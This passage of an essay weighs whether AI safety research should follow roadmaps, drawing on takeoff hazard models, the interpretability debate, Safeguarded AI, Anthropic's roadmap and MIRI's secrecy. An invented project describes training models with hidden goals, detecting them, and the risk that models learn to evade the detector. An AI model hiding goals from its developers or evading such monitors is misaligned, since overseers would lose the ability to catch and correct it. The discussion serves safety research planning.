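A recent economic model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), gives a much higher value for a day. It covers a "takeoff" period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies race through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, and Gan presents them as a scenario.

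The model adds up risk as cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

so a probability of 75% means that H is about 1.39. At the racing companies' speed, slowing everyone enough to add a month would reduce H by about 0.083. That takes the probability from 75% to about 73%, so a day is worth roughly 0.07 points. This is about 50 times the break-even in the invented example. Scaling the hazard down to a 25% chance of catastrophe, the lower case that Gan considers, still gives about 0.04 points a day.

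However, the high value comes almost directly from one of the assumptions. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That is 35 percentage points over 365 days, or about 0.1 points a day, before any modelling. The 40% was the AI Futures Project's judgement about a system of safety rules, and Gan chose to treat it as the effect of a pause. Someone who thinks a pause would achieve much less will get a much lower value.

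A longer takeoff can be harmful in this model. It gives researchers more time to learn, but it also exposes people to dangerous systems for longer. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, slowing down would only increase the risk.

A project today would also be more likely to bring the takeoff forward than to shorten it, and Gan doesn't model the time before the takeoff. As a rough estimate from the same equations, if researchers learned a tenth as much in a month before the takeoff as in a month during it, losing a month before it would add about 0.3 points to the risk, or 0.01 points a day. This is still about seven times the break-even, though it depends on the same assumption about the pause.

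*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same model, examines when safety research does the most good. In the model, if a company moves some computing power from its customers to safety research at a steady rate, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Using more of that computing power early in the takeoff lowers the probability to about 51% with the same loss to customers, because knowledge gained early protects people for longer.

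Christiano's view that late work is more valuable seems to conflict with this, but the two views rest on different assumptions. In the main scenario, Gan assumes that safety researchers learn as much in a month from the same share of computing power at the start of the takeoff as at the end. Christiano expects safety research to become much more useful once systems are close enough to being dangerous to show the problems researchers want to study, such as deception. The conflict is also smaller than it seems, because even the start of the takeoff, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, is late compared with 2023.

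Gan's work on racing also suggests that a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its research needs a roadmap. In Gan's model, a catastrophe would ruin all three racing companies, but each takes account of only a third of the hazard it adds by going faster, and each wants to arrive first. Each therefore accepts another month of delay only if the month would cut cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the companies chose a common speed to maximise their joint value, which leaves out everyone else's losses, they would accept the month for a cut of 0.0025, about a thirtieth as much.

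### The dispute over planning interpretability

A roadmap is useful only if researchers can say something about where their work is going. Charbel-Raphaël thought interpretability researchers weren't saying enough. In his 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, he asked the teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind for "a written plan of what they expect to achieve".

Charbel-Raphaël started from interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce risk, and asked whether interpretability could do each job and whether another method would do it better. For example, many people hoped to use it to catch models that deceive their developers. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability and thought that only the two highest would help against deception, and Charbel-Raphaël put the field at level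 two.

He also doubted that interpretability would help people predict what future systems could do. Researchers had mostly used it to explain behaviour already discovered in other ways. One example is "grokking", in which a model suddenly learns a general rule long after memorising its training examples. Researchers noticed this before they looked inside the model to explain it.

Charbel-Raphaël was back-chaining, meaning that he began with the protection he wanted and asked what research would lead to it. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that people could hardly have described the uses of electricity before they knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical uses. Ngo called interpretability the best bet for understanding how deep learning works, and thought this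 was enough to recommend it.

He also thought that alignment researchers back-chain too much from the outcomes they want, and that they should do more forward-chaining by looking for questions on which they can get useful feedback now. He thought most machine learning researchers have the opposite fault. He did agree with Charbel-Raphaël that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability.

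Charbel-Raphaël answered that somebody could use Ngo's argument to defend any research direction by saying that its benefits are hard to imagine, so funders have to examine the case for each one. Ngo complained in turn that much of the post took the form "I don't see how" interpretability could do something, when nobody can see how to do it until someone invents the technique.

Electricity and astronomy are famous successes, like the discoveries that Hindsight and TRACES traced backward. An alchemist could have made the same argument for trying to turn lead into gold. But Ngo proposed a real test, whether a project will give useful feedback, rather than letting researchers follow their curiosity wherever it leads. A funder can apply this test without knowing what the results will be good for.

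Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind described a similar approach, speaking for himself, not the company. He saw interpretability mainly as a bet on creating new abilities that alignment researchers could build on. For example, if people could automatically check which topics a model's reasoning involved, AI systems in a debate could criticise each other's reasoning as well as their stated arguments. He didn't try to work backward from such uses to today's projects, because he thought it would be very hard to predict which abilities several more years of work would produce.

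Shah still had reasons for choosing some projects over others. He had become less interested in tracing by hand how models carry out simple algorithms, because researchers were using the same well-tested techniques each time. He liked practical tasks, such as fixing a fault in a model, because researchers who don't understand the model will fail at them.

He also thought Charbel-Raphaël was unfairly singling out interpretability. The complaint that it could help capabilities as well as safety applies to any technique for building aligned models. A funder who demands a roadmap for this reason should therefore demand one for most alignment research.

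Ryan Greenblatt's replies show that researchers can describe what success would look like without knowing how to achieve it. He thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model from its smallest parts upward, would have to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. By his standard, researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain 90% of what training had put into it. He estimated that fully explaining a model with a trillion parameters would take at least 200,000 pages. He thought the field was very far from this, because people were explaining carefully chosen parts and still doing badly. Others could disagree with his standard, but a funder could use it to check every year whether the field was getting closer.

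About a year and a half after writing the post, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his claims and concluded that he had been too pessimistic about what was technically possible. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into features that people can often recognise, worked much better than he had expected. Friends of his had tried the idea earlier without success. He was also surprised by an Anthropic study in which simple probes of a model's internal activity could detect when a planted bad behaviour was about to appear. He had become more sympathetic to exploratory work that might produce abilities nobody knows about yet, which is close to Shah's position.

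He still thought interpretability hadn't reliably predicted the behaviour of future systems, and he noted that the first major tests of deception had come from studying models' behaviour rather than their internals. He was grading himself, so this isn't strong evidence. But it suggests that a well-informed critic can be wrong about which techniques will work and still be roughly right about which problems they won't solve soon. A roadmap would therefore depend on more reliable judgement if it named the problem and left the technique open.

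### When surprises can do harm

Ngo's argument is weaker where an unplanned result may do serious harm. If people can't imagine the good uses of a discovery, they can't imagine all the bad ones either, so they can't assume the good will outweigh the bad. In most fields, people can expect to limit the bad uses afterwards, but researchers can't rely on this if the harm is that systems nobody can control arrive sooner.

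Ngo might reply that this still doesn't justify holding back useful work. He strongly opposes the argument that people shouldn't do something useful because it will encourage others to do something bad. He accepts that such arguments can be correct in theory, but says that in practice the perfect is often the enemy of the good. This is a sensible default if a day of speed-up loses 0.0002 points, but much less so if it loses 0.002.

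But unpredictability is also a problem for the roadmap. In the invented example, the roadmap completely removed the chance of a year-long speed-up, which assumes somebody knew in advance where the danger was. Suppose they could foresee only half of the ways it might happen. At 0.002 points a day, the project would then have a net loss of 0.0005 points with the roadmap, compared with a net gain of 0.00015 without it, because the team would have lost half its chance of success and kept much of the danger. To make up for the lost chance of success, the roadmap would have to prevent at least 68% of the expected harm from the year-long speed-up.

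A poor roadmap that halves a team's chance of success can easily be worse than no roadmap. Some defenders of planning say that even a poor plan is better than none, which is true if planning has no drawbacks.

Soares thinks that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to speed up AI, but that it could speed it up by a lot if it does, because nobody else is about to have the same idea. He thinks the speed-ups from mainstream research are usually small. If he is right, the problem is harder, because the large speed-ups that would justify a roadmap come mostly from the research whose results are hardest to foresee.

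Demanding a roadmap is easiest to justify when someone can already name the harmful result and explain how it would happen. By September 2020, people could have done this for RLHF. Another clear case is a team that has to invent a cheaper way to train models before it can run its safety experiments. Demanding a roadmap for early work on tiny networks is much harder to justify if the only objection is that the work might produce something unexpected.

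*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* proposes a much stricter standard, under which anyone who wants to advance capabilities for the sake of alignment should have an overwhelming case rather than just a plausible one. Companies and investors reward advances in capabilities, so people will find arguments for them more easily than arguments against. A single group can also go ahead without asking anyone else, so these advances happen more often than they should.

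The warning about incentives also applies to calculations like the invented example. A team that fills in its own numbers can easily arrive at a net gain. But Conjecture was writing about people who advance capabilities on purpose, and hardly any exploratory project could meet the same standard. The team in the example has a 95% chance of achieving none of its planned safety gain, so it could never make an overwhelming case, even if a day of speed-up did almost no harm.

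A funder could instead first try to find out whether the research is likely to advance capabilities at all. Gan considers a regulator that must choose a fixed division of computing power before it knows how safety research works. In the worst case, the probability of catastrophe is 5.9 points higher than it would be with a fully informed choice. Learning in advance whether safety work also advances capabilities would eliminate this gap, while learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive would not reduce it at all. The result covers only simple rules and assumes that the regulator gets a perfect answer for free, but it suggests that funders should put more effort into looking for side effects.

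Suppose that, in the invented example, reviewers could recognise the dangerous discovery when it appeared and contain it before anyone else learned of it, while leaving the rest of the project alone. At 0.002 points a day, the net gain would be about 0.0038 points, almost three times as much as with the roadmap. The reviewers would have to see the discovery before publication and understand what it could do, but they wouldn't need to predict it.

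## What would a useful roadmap contain?

A roadmap is worth having only if the harmful speed-up it prevents outweighs the safety gains it gives up. To prevent the speed-up, researchers have to name the by-products they expect and the people who could use them. To keep most of the safety gains, they have to find where safe and dangerous work separate, so that they can avoid only the dangerous part. They will miss some by-products, so they also need conditions for stopping and rules about what to publish. Nobody can weigh any of this unless the researchers first explain what the work is for and how they will know that each step has succeeded.

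### An invented interpretability project

In this invented example, a team wants to find out whether an AI model is pursuing a goal it hides from its developers.

"Understanding deception" is too vague to be an end state, so the team chooses a measurable one. Before a company lets a new model do research unsupervised, an outside auditor should be able to test it for hidden goals, catching at least 90% of them and raising false alarms on no more than 1% of honest models. The test lowers the risk only if the company holds back a model that fails, so the team needs a company's agreement before it starts.

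The false alarm rate matters more than it may seem to. If one model in 50 has a hidden goal, then 100 out of 5,000 do. The auditor catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 49 of the other 4,900, so about 65% of its alarms are real. If the false alarm rate were 10% instead of 1%, only about 16% would be real, and the company would soon learn to ignore them.

The team then works backward to four steps.

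| Step | Evidence that completes it | Likely by-product | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Train small models to have hidden goals | Outsiders who question the models can't tell them from honest ones | A recipe for hiding a goal in a model | Anyone who wants to sabotage a model |
| 2. Find signs of these goals inside the models | The signs also reveal kinds of hidden goal that the team didn't train | A detailed account of how models plan | Designers of more capable models |
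| 3. Build a detector | It meets both targets in a blind test | A score that developers can train models to improve | Developers who want their models to pass |
| 4. Test large models at the company | An outside auditor gets the same results | Confidence to release more capable models | The company and its competitors |

Step 3 requires many test models. A detector that caught only 90% of hidden goals would have about a 5% chance (0.9^29) of catching 29 out of 29. If the team's detector catches all 29, the team can be fairly confident that the true rate is above 90%. To be equally confident that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the team needs to test 299 honest models without a false alarm. It can make that many variants of a small model, as long as it makes them differ in more than trivial ways. It can't do this with the company's largest models, so the evidence for step 4 will be weaker,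 and the team should say so at the start.

Safe and dangerous work diverge after step 2. To build a detector, the team needs to know which patterns of activity appear when a model pursues a goal, but not why some models plan better than others, which a designer would want to know. So the team studies planning only as far as the detector requires. The drawback is that a full explanation of planning might have led to a better detector.

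The roadmap branches again at step 3. A developer could use the detector to test finished models, or could train a model until the detector stops raising alarms. That training might remove the hidden goal, but it might also teach the model to hide the goal better, so the team allows the detector only for testing.

The team also agrees on what would make it stop:

- If somebody finds a way to train models with 5% less computation, work on that finding stops until a reviewer from outside the team has looked at it.
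- If a model can learn to evade the detector with a day of further training, the team goes back to step 2.
- If the detector still misses unfamiliar goals after 18 months, the project ends.

The 5% is a judgement about how much speed-up to tolerate. For a developer that quadruples its computation every year, a 5% saving equals about two weeks of growth. The company has to accept the conditions too, because the researchers may leave, as Christiano left OpenAI before it released ChatGPT.

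Finally, the team decides what it will publish before it has any results, because once there is a discovery, the researchers will want credit and the company may want to sell it. The team agrees to publish error rates and failed methods immediately, and to give the detector only to auditors. It will keep the recipe for hiding goals and any efficiency tricks private for a year, or until somebody else publishes them. If a result doesn't fit these categories, two outside reviewers have 30 days to decide what to do with it.

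A year of secrecy is worth less the more likely others are to do the same work in that time. If five other groups each have a 10% chance of finding the same trick within the year, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^5, or 59%, so secrecy will probably hold for the full year. With fifty such groups, the chance is about half a percent, and the team might as well publish. The safety gain also shrinks when others are likely to do the work, so a detector that fifty other groups are about to build isn't worth much effort.

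### Who will use the results?

The last column of the table is the hardest to fill in. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the safety of any technical field depends on who applies its results. An obedient AI system can help its user build an unsafe one, and a truthful system can tell the user how. Critch thinks advances in alignment almost always make powerful AI arrive sooner, because companies immediately use them to ship products and improve their own tools. But he doesn't think earlier is always worse. If AI arrived very late, for example, a huge stock of unused computing power might let it improve abruptly.

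If Critch is right, writing a roadmap requires knowledge of neural networks and also of what the company sells, who its competitors are and what its government might demand.

One reply to Critch is that research can be worth doing even if it isn't safe in everyone's hands. Someone who thinks an AI system that obeys nobody is much more dangerous than one that obeys the wrong people can expect work on obedience to help on average. This is a fair point, and a roadmap shouldn't demand a guarantee of safety. But the average depends on who is likely to have the most powerful systems, which can change during a project, so the team in the example should recheck the last column at each step.

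Publishing research can also change who benefits from it. In the discussion of Critch's argument, one person praised research showing how easily people can strip the safeguards from an openly released model. Another pointed out that the work was useful because everyone could read it. If only one unscrupulous company had the results, it would only have learned how to remove safeguards.

### Whole brain emulation

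Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. In May 2007, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute invited experts in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology to discuss what this would take. Sandberg and Bostrom turned the discussion into a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). IEET's announcement, *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008), described emulation as a formidable problem with an apparently well-defined goal that people might reach by extending current technology.

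The roadmap divides the problem into scanning the brain, translating the scans into a model, and simulating the model. Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how much detail an emulation would need, so they estimated the computing power for several levels. A model of neurons that send each other pulses would need about 10^18 calculations a second, and one that included the chemistry inside the cells about 10^25. Giving separate estimates is a good way to deal with an uncertain assumption, because readers can see which conclusions depend on it. In 2022 an American supercomputer reached the lower figure, but nobody had a scan of a human brain to run on it. Because the roadmap treats the three parts separately, readers can easily see which one is behind.

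The workshop deliberately left out the social and economic consequences of emulation. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a consequence that matters a great deal for whether people should follow the roadmap. Researchers might learn enough about the brain to build AI that borrows some of its methods before they can copy a whole brain. Bostrom worried that such an AI could be especially dangerous because, built on a partial understanding of the brain, it might not have anything like the human motives that an emulation would at least start with.

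As an invented example, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without special support for emulation research. With support, it is 10% if emulations come first and 30% if brain-inspired AI does. Support then reduces the risk only if emulations are more likely than not to come first. The 10% also has to include the risk from more advanced AI arriving later, which, as Bostrom pointed out, a world with emulations would still face.

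A roadmap that considered by-products might therefore favour some parts of the work over others. Copying a brain mostly requires good scans and models of individual neurons, while brain-inspired AI requires an understanding of how the brain learns. Funders could choose to support scanning and not theories of learning, though this would not remove the danger, because a detailed map of a brain might reveal how it learns.

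Companies built today's AI by training networks only loosely inspired by the brain, long before anyone was close to emulating a person. This shows that a roadmap can describe one route carefully while another succeeds first, though it doesn't settle whether Bostrom was right to worry about brain-inspired AI.

### Mirror life

Biologists have found a much clearer dividing point in research on mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking these down, so drugs made from them could last longer in a patient.

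In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* against making a living mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a bacterium whose molecules are mirror images of the usual ones. The viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with very little to stop it. The group, several of whom had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, thought making one was at least a decade away.

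They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or do research with that goal, and that funders refuse to support it, unless strong new evidence shows that mirror life would be safe. They did not want to restrict mirror molecules in general. A chemist can make a known quantity of a mirror drug and stop, but a mirror bacterium could make more of itself. The proposed limit therefore avoids most of the danger and gives up very little of the medical benefit.

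The limit is less clear for research that comes close to making a mirror cell. One disputed case is a mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins. It would make mirror drugs much cheaper to produce, but would also be one of the most important parts of a mirror cell. Some scientists want to stop before building one, while others think it is still too far from a living cell to justify giving up the benefits.

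Scientists continued the discussion at a conference in Paris in June 2025, and that year UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. These recommendations don't bind laboratories. The plan depends on everyone's restraint, because a single group could endanger the whole world.

AI safety researchers can't easily copy this approach. Hardly anyone would make money from a mirror bacterium, and the people able to build one are few enough to know each other. A cheaper way to train AI models is valuable immediately, and thousands of people are looking for one. Interpretability also has no obvious point where the danger starts, as reproduction is for mirror life. Mirror life is still a useful example because the scientists wrote down what they wanted to keep as well as what they wanted to avoid, about a decade before they expected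 anyone to reach the limit.

### Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the UK government. It originally aimed to build what ARIA called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. If an AI system ran an electricity grid, for example, experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must never happen to it. The AI system would propose a way to run the grid, with a proof that it met the specification. A small trusted program would check the proof before anyone acted on the proposal.

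The programme had three overlapping stages. Researchers would develop the mathematical language and proof-checking software, then train AI systems to use them, then try the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The programme also had an argument for why success would make the world safer. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, ARIA hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

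ARIA seems to have recognised that the training stage needed the most care. It planned to give £18 million for this work to a single non-profit, which would have needed strong governance and security, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the stage. The programme director, David Dalrymple, explains why in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, so he now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon exist anyway. When he told colleagues that he would probably reject all the proposals, the agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop right away, and Dalrymple realised that they could.

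ARIA's plan rested on false assumptions, which is a common objection to roadmaps. It assumed that ARIA needed to train specialised AI systems, and that governments and companies might agree on gatekeepers in time. Within about two years, ARIA had given up on the first assumption and considered the second much less likely. But the mistake did fairly little damage, because the stages were separate and ARIA could cancel one, move its £18 million to the software and keep going. ARIA might have acted sooner if the plan had included a written condition, such as reviewing the training stage whenever ordinary models reached a certain level. Instead, the decision depended on somebody asking the right question in a conversation.

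The new plan gives more attention to testing. Ammann says the programme now concentrates on tools that let large numbers of AI agents write software and prove that it is correct, with cybersecurity as the first use. Teams that apply under the call for proposals opened in September 2026 will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each system they build, so a team that has made a false assumption about its software should find out within a couple of months. The programme ends in 2027.

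Its treatment of by-products is harder to defend. ARIA will release the tools openly so that AI companies can use them to "advance formal reasoning capabilities", and Dalrymple expects companies to train their models with the tools. A proof checker is good for this because a model can't pass by finding a trick that works only on a few test cases. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers has already produced large gains in mathematical reasoning, for example in DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

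Dalrymple calls this a "win-win", since models that are better at proofs will make the tools more useful. He may be right, but he also says the tools could be invaluable to AI companies, in which case they would probably make some capabilities arrive sooner. How much this matters depends on whether better proofs help mainly with secure software or with reasoning in general, which ARIA's explanation of the change doesn't address. The strict conditions on governance and security applied to the stage that ARIA cancelled. The revised plan does fund research on how to govern the open tools, including how to avoid leaving the harms of AI-assisted research "as externalities", but it would be more useful to know what finding would make ARIA delay a release.

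### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks has required it to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the roadmap as a set of ambitious but achievable goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and public policy. The goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic promises to report openly on whether it meets them. The roadmap is meant to force different parts of the company to cooperate on work that may conflict with its immediate commercial interests.

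Some of the goals have good completion tests. For one, Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and abandoned goals, records that the company had "moderate confidence" of success by January 2027. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two for each. Anthropic judged the result itself, but readers can at least compare it with the target.

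Other goals also changed. Anthropic postponed part of a project on extremely secure research facilities from May to September 2026, and explained publicly that it wanted to work on more ordinary security improvements first. In October it retired its only alignment goal, which was about keeping its models' behaviour in line with a published set of principles called Claude's Constitution. It had done much of what it planned, but had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than intended. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic had goals with target dates for security, safeguards and policy, but none for alignment.

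The public roadmap doesn't discuss whether work on alignment or interpretability could make models more capable as a by-product, and it sets no points at which such work should stop. Anthropic removes sensitive details before publication, so the full version, which all its full-time employees can read, may address these issues. But a general statement about by-products would hardly need to be secret.

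The goal for the jailbreak finder, for example, covers only how well the system should work, not who may use it or what Anthropic would do if somebody stole it. These omissions matter because a system that beats human experts at getting past safeguards against biological weapons would be very useful to somebody who wanted to get past them, much as the toxicity filter was in the drug-discovery experiment. Anthropic plans to publish a detailed account of its results, presumably without the dangerous parts, and the roadmap mentions withholding details that could help attackers.

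In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic lists several ways it may speed up AI development by helping other developers. They might train their own models on Claude's answers, learn from leaks or from studying Anthropic's models, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that AI is profitable. Anthropic leaves safety research off this list and counts it among the company's benefits, noting that it publishes most of its technical safety research. It also argues that acceleration could be good or bad overall, because it might leave less time for research and regulation or might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states.

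Anthropic therefore counts the acceleration from its products as a possible harm but doesn't count any from its safety research. That may be a reasonable judgement about the size of each effect, because selling a leading model surely speeds up AI more than a typical interpretability paper does. But the scaling laws, which several of Anthropic's founders worked on, show that research done partly for safety can lead to much larger models.

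A plan can also include acceleration on purpose. *The Checklist*, a 2024 essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, sets out the stages a developer would have to go through to make AI safe. One of the first tasks is "Not Missing the Boat on Capabilities", because Bowman thinks safety work depends heavily on access to the most advanced technology. Reasoning backward from a safe outcome therefore doesn't guarantee a cautious plan. Readers would need an estimate of the speed-up to decide whether the access is worth it.

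Anthropic's conditions for stopping are in the policy, not the roadmap, and they depend on its competitors. It promises to delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model that can do the work of its whole research staff or that doubles the pace of AI progress, and if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Without a clear lead, it doesn't promise to pause, though it says it might. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, which is the objection that others will do the work anyway, applied to a whole company.

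The objection has some force for training a leading model, which several companies can do. It is much weaker for a discovery that only one team has made. Anthropic could promise to keep such a discovery private for some months whatever its competitors did. This would be a much smaller sacrifice than a pause, but Anthropic's published goals don't include such a promise.

The company can also change both documents whenever it likes. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects them to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but concludes that they rest mainly on trust. He found nothing in the roadmap that seemed likely to bind the company in an important way.

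### MIRI's secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, went much further in restricting publication. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that most of its new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Researchers would keep a result private unless someone specifically decided to release it, usually because they expected publication to help safety. MIRI was trying to understand the basic principles of intelligent systems, and an insight into those principles might have helped people build them.

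Soares also thought that secrecy would help his researchers think. They could follow an idea wherever it led without worrying about whether it was safe to share, and they wouldn't have to spend time making it presentable. This is an advantage over reviewing every paper just before publication, because by then a researcher may already have avoided the most interesting questions.

In December 2020 Soares reported that the research had largely failed. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, were no longer hopeful enough about it to make it their main effort. By early 2024 the institute had put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

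MIRI's research might have failed even if it had been public, because the problem was extremely hard. Outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy kept anything dangerous from AI companies, or whether a mathematician elsewhere would have spotted a mistake in the first month. Other people may also be repeating experiments that MIRI knows don't work. If the results were too weak to help with alignment, many of them were probably too weak to be dangerous, and MIRI could have published those at little risk.

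A rough calculation shows how much time a team can lose without outside criticism. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its approach has a fatal flaw, which outsiders would find after six months but the team alone would take three years to find. Secrecy then wastes 15 months of the team's work on average. That loss may be worth accepting if the secret is a cheaper way to train AI models, but probably not if it is a theory that nobody knows how to apply.

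That is why the team in the invented project publishes its failures at once and puts a time limit on most of its secrets. MIRI's rule treated all new results alike and required a reason for releasing them. Under a rule like that, someone has to find the time to argue for each release, and doing nothing is easiest. With a time limit, someone has to argue for keeping a result secret after the limit passes.

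Keeping results private also hurts researchers' careers, because they find jobs by pointing to what they have published. Szilard and Breit had to allow for this when they asked physicists to keep results secret. A funder today could promise to describe a researcher's unpublished work to future employers.

Private review can restore some of the lost criticism. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it also received unpublished evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this included an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. METR (2026) then published its view that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. For example, it thought a survey of how staff used the model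 provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people tend to answer such questions inaccurately.

So a company can keep details private and still face serious public criticism, as long as the reviewer is free to publish its conclusions. Anthropic's policy now includes rules for such reviews. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they get 30 days for the review, in which they also judge whether the company was right to withhold information. But the policy requires a review only when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the bodies that oversee the company, requests one. A review the Trust requests may stay private. The rules apply to reports about the risks of models, not to decisions about which safety research to publish.

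A single reviewer is also a poor substitute for a whole field. METR could recognise a weak survey because it had run similar ones. When a theory is unfamiliar, nobody knows who will spot a mistake, and each added reviewer makes the work harder to keep secret.
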